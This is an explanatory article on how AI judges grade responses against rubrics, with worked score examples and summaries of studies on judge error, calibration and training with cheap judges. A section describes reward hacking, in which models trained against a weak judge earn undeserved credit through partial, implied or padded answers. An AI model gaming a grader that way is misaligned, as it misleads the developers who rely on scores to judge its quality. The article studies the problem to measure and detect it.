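# What an AI judge's rubric scores say about whether the criteria are truly met

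## How a rubric turns a judge's verdicts into a score

A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading a piece of work. The idea comes from educational measurement, where rubrics made a grader's unspoken standards explicit so that another grader could apply them (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*). Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use rubrics to grade answers that have no single correct wording, such as medical advice or a legal analysis. They use the scores to compare models, and some also use them to train models.

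Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgement, and an analytic rubric asks for a rating on each of several qualities. An atomic rubric, as Chen and colleagues call it, breaks quality down into statements that are each either true or false of the response. Rubric judges mostly use atomic rubrics. Each statement is a criterion with points attached. A response gains points for meeting a positive criterion, which describes something wanted, and loses points for meeting a negative one, which describes a fault.

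Experts are slow at checking which criteria a response meets, so a second language model, called a judge, can do it instead. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) audited the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, using a judge to check 41,180 pairs of summary and criterion.

### From prompt to score

The model under test responds to a prompt, usually a stored conversation that ends with a user's question. Grading software then puts the conversation, the response and one criterion into a fixed template of instructions and sends it to the judge. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the template from HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark from OpenAI. Under this template, the judge must give a short explanation and a true-or-false answer to whether the response meets the criterion. If the criterion has several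 parts, the answer should be true only when the response meets them all, although examples introduced by "such as" need not all appear. For a negative criterion, "true" means that the fault is present. The software calls the judge separately for each criterion and then calculates the score from the answers.

Whether a response satisfies a criterion is easy to confuse with the judge's verdict on it. Satisfaction, written S, is 1 if the criterion's statement is true of the response and 0 if it is false. The verdict, written V, is 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if it answers no. S depends on the response and the meaning of the criterion, while V also depends on which model is judging, how the template words the question and sometimes chance.

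Only V goes into the score. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, explain why: satisfaction of a criterion written in ordinary language "is not directly computable", so a judge has to supply a value. With p for a criterion's points, the common formula is

score = (p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive points)

A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. The formula also treats the criteria as independent, as Dhole and colleagues point out. A dangerous recommendation therefore subtracts only its own points, however good or bad the rest of the answer is.

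Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot about taking antibiotics left over from last year. The rubric for the chatbot's answer has four criteria, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on one of them.

| Criterion | Points | Satisfaction (S) | Verdict (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics will not help with a cold | +5 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if a fever persists | +3 | 1 | 1 |
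| Asks about drug allergies | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends taking the leftover antibiotics | −4 | 0 | 1 |

The response includes the first two pieces of advice but no question about allergies, and it mentions the leftover pills only in a warning against them. The positive points add up to 10. Putting S into the formula in place of V gives the true score, (5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.8. But the judge mistook the warning for a recommendation and marked the negative criterion as met, so the reported score is (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4, half the true score.

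More generally, the reported score differs from the true one by the sum of p × (V − S) over all the criteria, divided by the positive points. A wrong verdict therefore changes the score in proportion to the criterion's points, and wrong verdicts can offset each other. If the judge had also wrongly credited the response with asking about allergies, the score would have been 0.6, which is closer to the true score than the result with only one mistake. Nobody could have known this from the score alone.

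Negative points also allow a score below zero. A response that met only the last criterion in the table would get −0.4. Benchmarks differ in when they clip negative scores to zero. HealthBench averages over all its conversations and clips only the average to the range from 0 to 1, so a single conversation can keep a negative score, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on summarising clinical evidence, sets a floor of zero for each response. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) also clips each response, even though it is meant to describe HealthBench's own method. With the same verdicts, two responses that score −0.4 and 0.8 average 0.2 if clipping comes after averaging and 0.4 if it comes before.

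### Who writes the criteria and who judges

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that 262 physicians contributed over 11 months, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) gives the total as 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, never zero. Agnoli and colleagues quote one worth +7 for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and one worth −8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 30% of the criteria in their audit described content to avoid. They used HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. By its verdicts, Google's summaries earned 38.2% of the available points.

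*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, applies much the same scheme to finance and law. The team recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each, 19,356 in all. The instructions asked for criteria that are true or false, cover one aspect each and contain everything a grader needs. For each criterion, the writer chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number of points within that level's range, such as 8 to 10 for critically important or −1 to −3 for slightly detrimental. Independent experts later reviewed the criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them. The judge is o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which the team chose for its low cost after finding that it agreed with experts about as well as GPT-4.1 did. The best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law.

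Akyürek and colleagues also report a second score, which they use to compare categories of criteria. It measures where a response's total falls between the lowest and highest totals its rubric allows. In the antibiotics example those totals are −4 and 10, so the true score becomes 12 ÷ 14, or 0.86, and the false "met" lowers it to 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. The judge's mistake lowers this score by 0.29, compared with 0.4 for the first score.

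LifeSearch has no negative points. Wang, Jin and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent built it (*LIFESEARCH*, 2026) to test deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web in many steps and write a report. It has 203 tasks in Chinese and English. Trained annotators wrote its 4,014 criteria, with finance experts helping on financial tasks. The guidelines call for affirmative wording, along the lines of "the response should state that Plan A costs 20 dollars a month". Weights run from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, so scores never need clipping. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, marks each criterion as pass or fail. The team chose it from 11 configurations of four models after experts had labelled 402 criteria by hand, and it matched the experts' agreed answers on 84.25% of them.

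Wang and colleagues define the central term of their formula as whether the report satisfies the criterion (S), but they fill it in with the judge's label (V). The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 63.4%, and they conclude that it leaves 36.6% of the weight unsatisfied. That may be about right, but the judge disagreed with the experts on roughly one labelled criterion in six. The conclusion holds only if those errors roughly cancel out, and an accuracy figure cannot show whether they do.

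### Two gaps between a response and its quality

A rubric score can mislead because the judge's verdict can be wrong about whether a criterion is met. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example adapted from a real case. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant rightly refuses, but its refusal reveals a hidden instruction it had been told not to mention. The criterion is that the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge marked this as met because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the human annotators marked it as not met. The verdict V is therefore 1, while satisfaction S is 0 if the annotators are right.

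How often this happens depends on the task. Peng and colleagues collected 2,458 such cases and checked the judges' verdicts against reference labels from human annotators. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. The highest score was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on the much longer records of coding agents.

A person's reference label can itself be wrong, so it is not entirely clear how much of the remainder is due to the judge's errors. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The program determines S without relying on anyone's opinion, yet their twelve judges matched it on only 81% to 91% of criteria.

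The gap also shows up when only the judge changes. Flathers and colleagues had three judges use the same rubrics to grade the same responses from 20 models to 610 mental-health conversations. The judges ranked the models almost identically, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them an average of 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them an average of 0.045 below it. If each criterion has one true answer, at least two of the three judges' average scores must be wrong.

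An answer can also satisfy a rubric without being a good answer. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Rubrics Fail*, using answers that OpenAI's o3 model had written to medical questions, including 500 from HealthBench. They had another model insert one clinically relevant error into a copy of each answer, changing nothing else. The errors came in 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. A judge then scored the original and the altered answer separately against the same rubric. In one illustration, a dose 100 times too high doesn't change the score.

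Ties like this were the most common result on all three medical benchmarks in the study. The team measured the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means the rubric scores do not distinguish the original answers from the altered ones. HealthBench scored 0.599, and HealthBench Professional, a successor with far fewer criteria per question, scored near 0.5. Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers per answer, and found in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which reviewers readily agreed were serious, were among the errors that rubric scoring detected least often.

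The judge may have caused some of these ties. If a rubric contains a broad criterion such as "is medically accurate", a planted error makes it false, and a judge that still marks it as met has made an ordinary mistake about S. Criteria that recur across many questions did separate the answers less well than question-specific ones (0.54 against 0.61). But ties remained the most common result when Farrow and colleagues regraded HealthBench answers with two other judges, and they conclude that the main limit is coverage, because no criterion addressed the fact that the error changed. An experiment on a separate set of medical questions supports this conclusion. Deleting the fact-checking criteria from detailed machine-written rubrics raised ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%. Because the errors were artificial, the study cannot establish how often real answers contain mistakes of this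 kind, but it does show that a judge with perfect verdicts would still miss many of them.

The mismatch can also penalize a good answer. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan and found a criterion about a cough syrup whose Japanese version has different ingredients. If they had replaced only the drug's name, the criterion would have deducted points for an accurate description of the Japanese product. The score would have been unfair even if the judge had applied the criterion faithfully. The remedy was a better criterion, and Japanese physicians had to decide what it should require.

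Disputes about rubric judges mostly concern V and S, and they come down to four views of what the judge's output is:

- On the first view, a good judge's verdicts are close enough to the truth that the score can stand for the share of points the response really earned.
- On the second, the judge should give each criterion a soft score between 0 and 1, which *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives from the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and that number is the probability that the response meets the criterion.
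- On the third, a verdict is a measurement by an imperfect instrument, and a sample of cases graded by both people and the judge makes it possible to estimate the errors and correct the average score for them.
- On the fourth, some criteria have no single true answer, so for them a verdict reports one defensible reading among several and there is no S for it to match.

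## First view: the judge's verdict can stand in for the truth

Many benchmark designers fix a judge, a prompt and a rubric, and read the judge's verdicts as facts about the response. Maloo (2026) takes this approach in *KWBench*, which tests whether language models notice what kind of problem a professional task really poses, for example that a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline reveals what the buyer thinks the company is worth. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, sees a response and one criterion at a time and decides whether the response passes. Maloo considers the judge's whole job to be answering a simple yes-or-no question about a text. The benchmark uses the same judge, prompt and rubric for every model, and counts a criterion as met when the judge says yes.

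This view can be a claim about definitions or about error rates. The strong form defines satisfaction as the judge's verdict, so V equals S and the judge cannot be wrong. This has some support, because many criteria are vague at the edges and somebody has to decide how much is enough. For example, Maloo tells the judge to pass a response that addresses the substance of a criterion, even imperfectly. This is a decision about what "met" means, and no fact about the response could show it to be mistaken.

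But the strong form has odd consequences. In the antibiotics example, the response would by definition have recommended the leftover pills, because the judge misread its warning. Replacing the judge would change the meaning of every criterion, so the three judges in Flathers and colleagues' mental-health study would not be disagreeing, even though their average scores differed. And if one judge gave conflicting verdicts on the same response, the criterion would be both met and unmet, unless the definition specified which verdict counts.

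Even theoretical work on rubrics distinguishes a judge's verdict from whether a criterion is met. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 if the response satisfies it. The definition doesn't mention a judge, and the paper counts a judge's mistakes as noise. The strong form of the first view, which equates the verdict with the truth, is coherent as a rule for labelling scores, but someone who reads that a medical chatbot meets 60% of its criteria wants to know about the chatbot's advice rather than the judge's verdicts.

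In the weak form of this view, S exists apart from the judge and verdicts are sometimes wrong, but the errors are too small to matter. Four good arguments support this empirical claim: the same judge grades every system, the results are repeatable, explicit criteria leave little to interpret, and errors average out over many criteria.

### One grader and explicit criteria

If a judge is equally lenient towards two systems, subtracting one score from the other removes the leniency. This would explain the near-identical rankings in Flathers and colleagues' study.

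This argument holds only if the judge's errors affect every system equally, and they don't always. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with known correct answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it made some of the same mistakes and so marked those wrong answers correct. Some judges also overestimated the accuracy of other models from their own provider. Using the same judge for every system can therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one than it is.

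*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides the best evidence for the next two arguments. Lin held the rubrics fixed and varied the judge, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded every set of answers three times. Because judges can agree and all be wrong, Lin also had them grade a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

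Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Nearly all the rest came from particular judges disagreeing about particular answers. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's marks as a writer by up to 0.143 of full marks, but changed the marks judges gave by at most 0.006. Six configurations of larger, more expensive models gave much the same scores. When a judge graded the same answer again, it gave exactly the same mark 73% of the time.

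Lin then deleted the criteria and their levels from the rubrics for 12 of the questions but kept the official answers. Reliability hardly changed, going from 0.880 to 0.888 on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. Deleting the official answers as well cut reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074. Without the official answers, judges could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question that they could solve themselves, but they mostly lost this ability on questions that could be settled only with the official answer.

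The title is slightly off, because the judges needed the answer key and the rest of the rubric added almost nothing. This suggests that a criterion leaves little to interpret when it includes the answer. A judge can check "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" by looking for that statement in the response, but to check "Is medically accurate" it has to supply the medical facts itself.

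It may also explain why the average scores of Lin's judges were so much closer together than those of other judges. They all fell within 0.012 of the group's mean, while the most lenient and the strictest of Flathers and colleagues' three judges were 0.122 apart. Those three judges scored conversations about mental health, which have no official answers. No person marked Lin's examination answers, so the study shows that its judges were interchangeable and got the two extremes right, but not whether they were right about the answers in between.

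### Do the errors average out?

A judge that makes many mistakes could still produce an accurate score if the mistakes cancel out. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and the judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, an average of two verdicts per response are wrong. The error on a single criterion (1 if the verdict is wrong, 0 if it is right) has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If the errors are independent, their mean over 20 criteria has a standard deviation of 0.3 ÷ √20, or about 0.067.

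The effect on the score depends on the direction of the errors. If every error credits a criterion that wasn't met, the score is on average 0.1 too high, with a standard deviation of 0.067. Averaging over more criteria reduces the standard deviation but not the 0.1. If the judge wrongly credits criteria as often as it wrongly refuses them, the average error is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.071.

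Independence is the weak point. A judge that misreads one passage, or takes a confident tone for competence, may get several criteria wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two criteria, the standard deviation of the mean becomes

0.3 × √((1 + 19ρ) ÷ 20)

At ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.174, more than two and a half times the independent figure. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, treats n votes whose errors correlate at ρ as equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. By this formula, twenty criteria at ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones. Adding more criteria barely helps, because the effective number never exceeds about 3.3. Even with a thousand criteria, the standard deviation would stay above 0.16.

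For yes-or-no verdicts, 0.3 is only a reasonable guess. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, tested for halo, the tendency of one impression to influence several ratings of the same piece of work. The leftover correlation between a judge's ratings of different traits of an essay averaged 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. However, these were ratings on a scale rather than yes-or-no verdicts, and the figures shifted a good deal with the method of calibration.

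Adding judges runs into the same problem, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.391 between nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE*, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models made correlated errors, as did more expensive versions.

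Shen and colleagues turn the averaging argument into a bound. Suppose a judge compares two responses by their total points, and one of them really is better. Let w be the list of weights, μ the list of edges (how far each criterion's verdict leans towards the better response on average) and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances of the noise around those averages. Then

probability of preferring the worse response ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw))

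The top of the fraction grows as criteria add information, and the bottom grows as their errors become more correlated. The bound assumes that every criterion has a positive edge, the noise has thin tails, and no two criteria have perfectly correlated noise. With equal weights, edges, variances and correlations, the exponent is −½ times the effective number of criteria times (μ/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation of one criterion's noise. If (μ/σ)² is 0.5, the probability of a wrong choice is below 0.7% with 20 uncorrelated criteria. At a correlation of 0.3, the bound rises to 47%. The true error rate may be far lower, but this bound is only slightly below the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

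Correlation also matters in practice. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers, GPT-4o with Shen and colleagues' refined rubrics was 70.0% accurate when the criteria had equal weights and 73.3% accurate when the weights discounted overlapping criteria.

Averaging over responses reduces error much more than averaging over criteria. If errors on different responses are independent, averaging over a benchmark of 500 responses reduces the standard deviation from 0.174 to less than 0.008. A benchmark average can be very stable even when the scores of individual responses are not. Averaging does not remove errors that the judge repeats from one response to the next.

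### Training with a cheap judge

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the weak form. The model in training writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A large training run needs many verdicts, so developers want a cheap judge.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdicts can stand in for the truth. The team trained small open models from the Qwen3 family on HealthBench and on PRBench's finance and law tasks, using 12 training judges. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as the trusted judges and scored the trained models' responses to held-out tasks, one criterion per call. The team then averaged the three results. All three trusted judges agreed on 81.5% of a sample of 454 criteria. Two human experts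 also checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no mistakes, although a judge with a 5% error rate would get all 50 right about one time in 13.

The team did not corrupt the rewards on purpose. The errors were the ones that the training judges made anyway, grading up to three criteria per call with little reasoning. The results on HealthBench's hard questions include both the successes and the failures:

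| Training judge | Agreement with trusted judges | Final score, 8-billion-parameter model | Final score, 1.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

With Gemma 4 26B as the judge, the larger model ended 1 point out of 100 behind its result with the best training judge, averaged across all its tests, at about 1% of the cost of grading with the trusted judges. The team also tried choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement. That rule ended 2.7 points behind on average, but 6.2 points behind on HealthBench's mixed set of questions, where it captured less than half of the available improvement. The worst judges did real damage, and with LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest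 model's HealthBench answers shrank to about one token, roughly a single word.

Within the middle range, a judge's agreement with the trusted judges was a poor guide to how training would turn out. Qwen3 8B agreed with them almost as often as Gemma 4 26B did, yet the models trained with it as the judge finished below their starting point. Plesner and colleagues could not find out why.

The 1 to 3 points are losses relative to the best training judge the team tried, so they don't measure the total loss from erroneous rewards. Training with a trusted judge was too expensive, so nobody knows how good a model it would have produced. The final scores also depend on the first view, because they use the trusted judges' verdicts in place of the truth.

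An earlier study with a real answer key measured the effect of errors more directly. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short programming problems, where running the tests shows whether the code passes, and randomly flipped some of the test results used as rewards. With 20% of rewards flipped, the larger Qwen3 model finished within 1 percentage point of the 89% it reached with clean rewards, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost 3 points. With 30% flipped, it finished within about 2 points. Performance dropped substantially when 40% or more were flipped.

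Training tolerated these flips because the average training signal still pushed the model in the right direction. In the main experiment, each flip reversed the results for every attempt at a problem together, which reversed the training signal. With probability p of a flip, the average signal is therefore 1 − 2p times the correct one, or 60% of full strength at a 20% flip rate. The noise was also fresh each time, so it contained no pattern for the model to learn.

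When a small language model predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the best score was 70.4%, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. With a larger judge, the score reached 87.1%. The two judges differed in both how often and how they erred, so this comparison can't isolate the cause of the gap. But a judge's mistakes depend on what the response says, which the model in training controls.

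### When the score becomes the target

When the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met, the model gets the same reward as if it had met it. If some kind of response reliably gets this undeserved credit, training will produce more of it, and the judge's error rate will rise even though the judge has not changed. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the improvement it is meant to measure.

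In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a panel of three stronger models regrade its responses at intervals, criterion by criterion. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria. During training, GPT-4o-mini's scores climbed steeply while the panel's levelled off. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit, the share that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%.

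A better judge reduced the problem. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel about 92% of the time, the share of new credits that were rejected stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and did not trend upward. Both judges made nearly the same kinds of mistake. Typically, they credited a response that met only part of a criterion, implied something it never stated, or was merely on the right topic.

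*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the stronger judges are not simply stricter. A judge with a fixed bias scores too high or too low by a constant amount, so its curve over the course of training is shifted up or down but keeps the right shape. Two such judges' curves would therefore rise and fall together. In the medical run, however, the score from the training judge, again GPT-4o-mini, rose to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same responses peaked at 31.2% and then declined. In science, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step softened the decline but did not stop it.

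As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, this argument could fail if the stronger judge's own errors change as the responses change. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by deliberately adding an error to an ordinary judge's score, in the form of a bonus for one irrelevant feature of style. They then tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. In the worst medical case, the trained model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. The same training without the bonus produced a score of 47.4.

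Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a trained model could also win undeserved high scores from a more trusted judge, and that agreement on fixed test data did not predict how well a judge would work in training. Both findings are directly relevant to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, which measured agreement on fixed responses and did not test for reward hacking. Its models' answers to the finance and law tasks grew to roughly twice their original length, close to the maximum allowed, and the added text could be useful detail or padding that raises the judge's scores.

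### Which uses the view supports

This view is strongest when someone compares systems that were not trained against the judge, using many responses and criteria that spell out what to look for. A developer who wants to know whether this month's model beats last month's can usually treat the verdicts as facts if the same judge scores both models and the gap between their scores is larger than the change that switching judges would cause.

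The argument is much weaker for a claim about the level of performance, such as Wang, Jin and colleagues' conclusion about how much of LifeSearch's weight the best agent leaves unsatisfied. That claim rests on a single score, so the judge's leniency can't cancel out as it could in a comparison between two scores.

Decisions about single responses are even riskier, especially when one verdict can decide the outcome. KWBench gives a response zero if it fails any of five mandatory criteria. If a judge wrongly failed 10% of met criteria, independently, a response that truly met all five would pass only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Averaging scores afterward can't correct these errors, because the zeros have already been assigned.

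During training, the judge's verdict may stand in for the truth only for a while. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the two scores rose together until about step 240. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the turning point without using a panel. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. This gap narrowed while the panel's score was rising. Under the weak judge, it stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end of the run.

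## Second view: the score is the probability that the criterion is met

A verdict earns the same points whether the judge was nearly certain or almost undecided. The second view records this difference by having the judge give a soft score, the probability that the response meets the criterion.

The response is already written, so S is either 1 or 0, and the probability describes the judge's uncertainty about which it is. When a radiologist puts the chance of a fracture at 80%, the figure describes how likely it is that the bone is broken, not how badly. In the same way, a soft score of 0.6 should mean a 60% chance that the response meets the criterion, not that it did 60% of what the criterion asks. If a criterion requires five warning signs and the response plainly lists three, the probability that the response meets it is close to 0.

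### The expected score

Let q be the probability that a criterion is met and p, as before, its points. The expected score is

(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive points)

A criterion adds p points with probability q and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds p × q. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so the average total is the sum of p × q over all the criteria, whether or not they are independent.

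Suppose a judge gives the four criteria in the antibiotics example soft scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected score is (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.67. Rounding each soft score to yes or no gives (5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.8, which happens to be the true score. If the probabilities are right, 0.67 is the average true score of many responses with these soft scores. No single response can have a true score of 0.67, because no combination of the points adds up to 6.7. Rounding would give all of these responses 0.8, which is 0.13 too high on average.

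Dependence between criteria affects the spread around the expected score. If the four criteria are independent, the standard deviation is 0.27. If the second criterion is never met without the first, the standard deviation rises to 0.31, while the expected score stays at 0.67.

The formula fails when a benchmark does more than add up points. Suppose a response is equally likely to score −0.4 or +0.4, so its expected score is 0. If the benchmark clips negative scores to 0, the possible scores become 0 and 0.4, and their average is 0.2. Clipping the expected score instead would give 0. When a benchmark sets a floor for each response's score, as EvidenceAgentBench does, calculating the expected score therefore requires knowing which criteria tend to be met together. HealthBench largely avoids this problem by clipping only the average over all conversations.

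KWBench's mandatory criteria cause the same difficulty. If each of five criteria is met with probability 0.9, the probability that all five are met could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how much the failures overlap.

### Where soft scores come from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. When a judge must answer in one word, these probabilities provide a candidate for q. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the prompt stops just before the answer, and the soft score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" has 0.08, the soft score is 0.9. The score measures how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" as the next word in that prompt.

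A judge can also write out a probability, which works even when its provider does not release token probabilities. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, told judges to write a single number from 0 to 1 for the probability that an answer was correct. One of their judges failed to produce a usable number 21% of the time, and the researchers counted each failure as 0.5. A stated probability is generated text, and nothing in the method makes it match how often the judge is right.

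Another approach is to ask the judge more than once. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected ten answers to the same prompt, with some randomness, and used the share that agreed with the majority as the judge's confidence. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned the randomness off and gave the judge each criterion in six differently worded prompts. Repeated sampling measures how often the judge repeats an answer, and rewording measures how much the answer depends on the phrasing.

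Neither of these is the probability that the verdict is right. The judge that mistook a warning about leftover antibiotics for a recommendation could make the same mistake in all ten samples and under all six wordings, and its soft score for the fault would then be 1. Disagreement is a sign that a verdict is doubtful, but a verdict can still be wrong when all the samples and wordings agree.

The remaining method uses hidden states, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt, instead of the judge's answer. A small classifier can learn from labelled examples to turn these numbers into a probability. The classifier predicts the verdict of whoever labelled the examples, whether people or another model.

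In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) used human labels in an early version of this idea, with answer probabilities rather than hidden states as inputs. They asked GPT-3.5, now several generations old, nine multiple-choice questions about each conversation between a user and an IT-help chatbot. A small neural network, trained on 741 sets of ratings by 24 people, then used GPT-3.5's probabilities for all the possible answers to predict how a particular rater would respond. Some of the network's parameters were shared across raters and others were specific to each rater. On a scale of 1 to 4, its typical error in predicting a rater's overall satisfaction was below 0.5, about half that of unadjusted GPT-3.5. Its predictions were still poor when it used only GPT-3.5's answer to the overall question, so most of the benefit came from the other eight questions. Averaging such predictions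 over raters estimates the share of people who would say yes, which differs from the probability that S is 1.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Soft scores are calibrated when each score matches the share of criteria with that score that are met. For example, about 80% of criteria scored 0.8 should be met. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which groups criteria with similar scores, finds the gap between each group's average score and the share of its criteria that are met, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size.

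Calibration alone does not make a judge useful. If 60% of all criteria are met, a judge that always outputs 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good response from a bad one. The Brier score also takes this into account. It is the average of (q − S)², so 0 is perfect and lower is better. For the antibiotics example, with S equal to 1, 1, 0 and 0, the soft scores give

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 4 = 0.045

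The original yes-or-no verdicts count as completely confident predictions, and one of the four was wrong, so their Brier score is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Answering 0.5 every time, which gives no information about whether a criterion is met, also scores 0.25.

For the expected score to be accurate, the judge has to be calibrated separately on criteria worth many points and criteria worth few. Suppose a judge gives every criterion 0.8. Half the criteria are worth 10 points and are met 60% of the time, and the other half are worth 2 points and are always met. The judge is calibrated overall, because 80% of the criteria are met. But responses earn only (10 × 0.6 + 2 × 1) ÷ 12 = 67% of the points on average, while the judge's soft scores give 80%. To compare two systems fairly, the judge also has to be calibrated on each system's responses.

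### A small judge's hidden states

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares generated verdicts, token probabilities and a hidden-state classifier in the same Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The team built two datasets for the comparison.

PointRubric has 1,042 general questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote the rubric for each question into six criteria: two firm requirements with a weight of 3 and four softer qualities with a weight of 1. Each question has four responses: one written to meet every criterion, one to fail, one to comply partly, and one written without seeing the rubric. GPT-4o then labelled every response on every criterion, which produced 25,008 labels.

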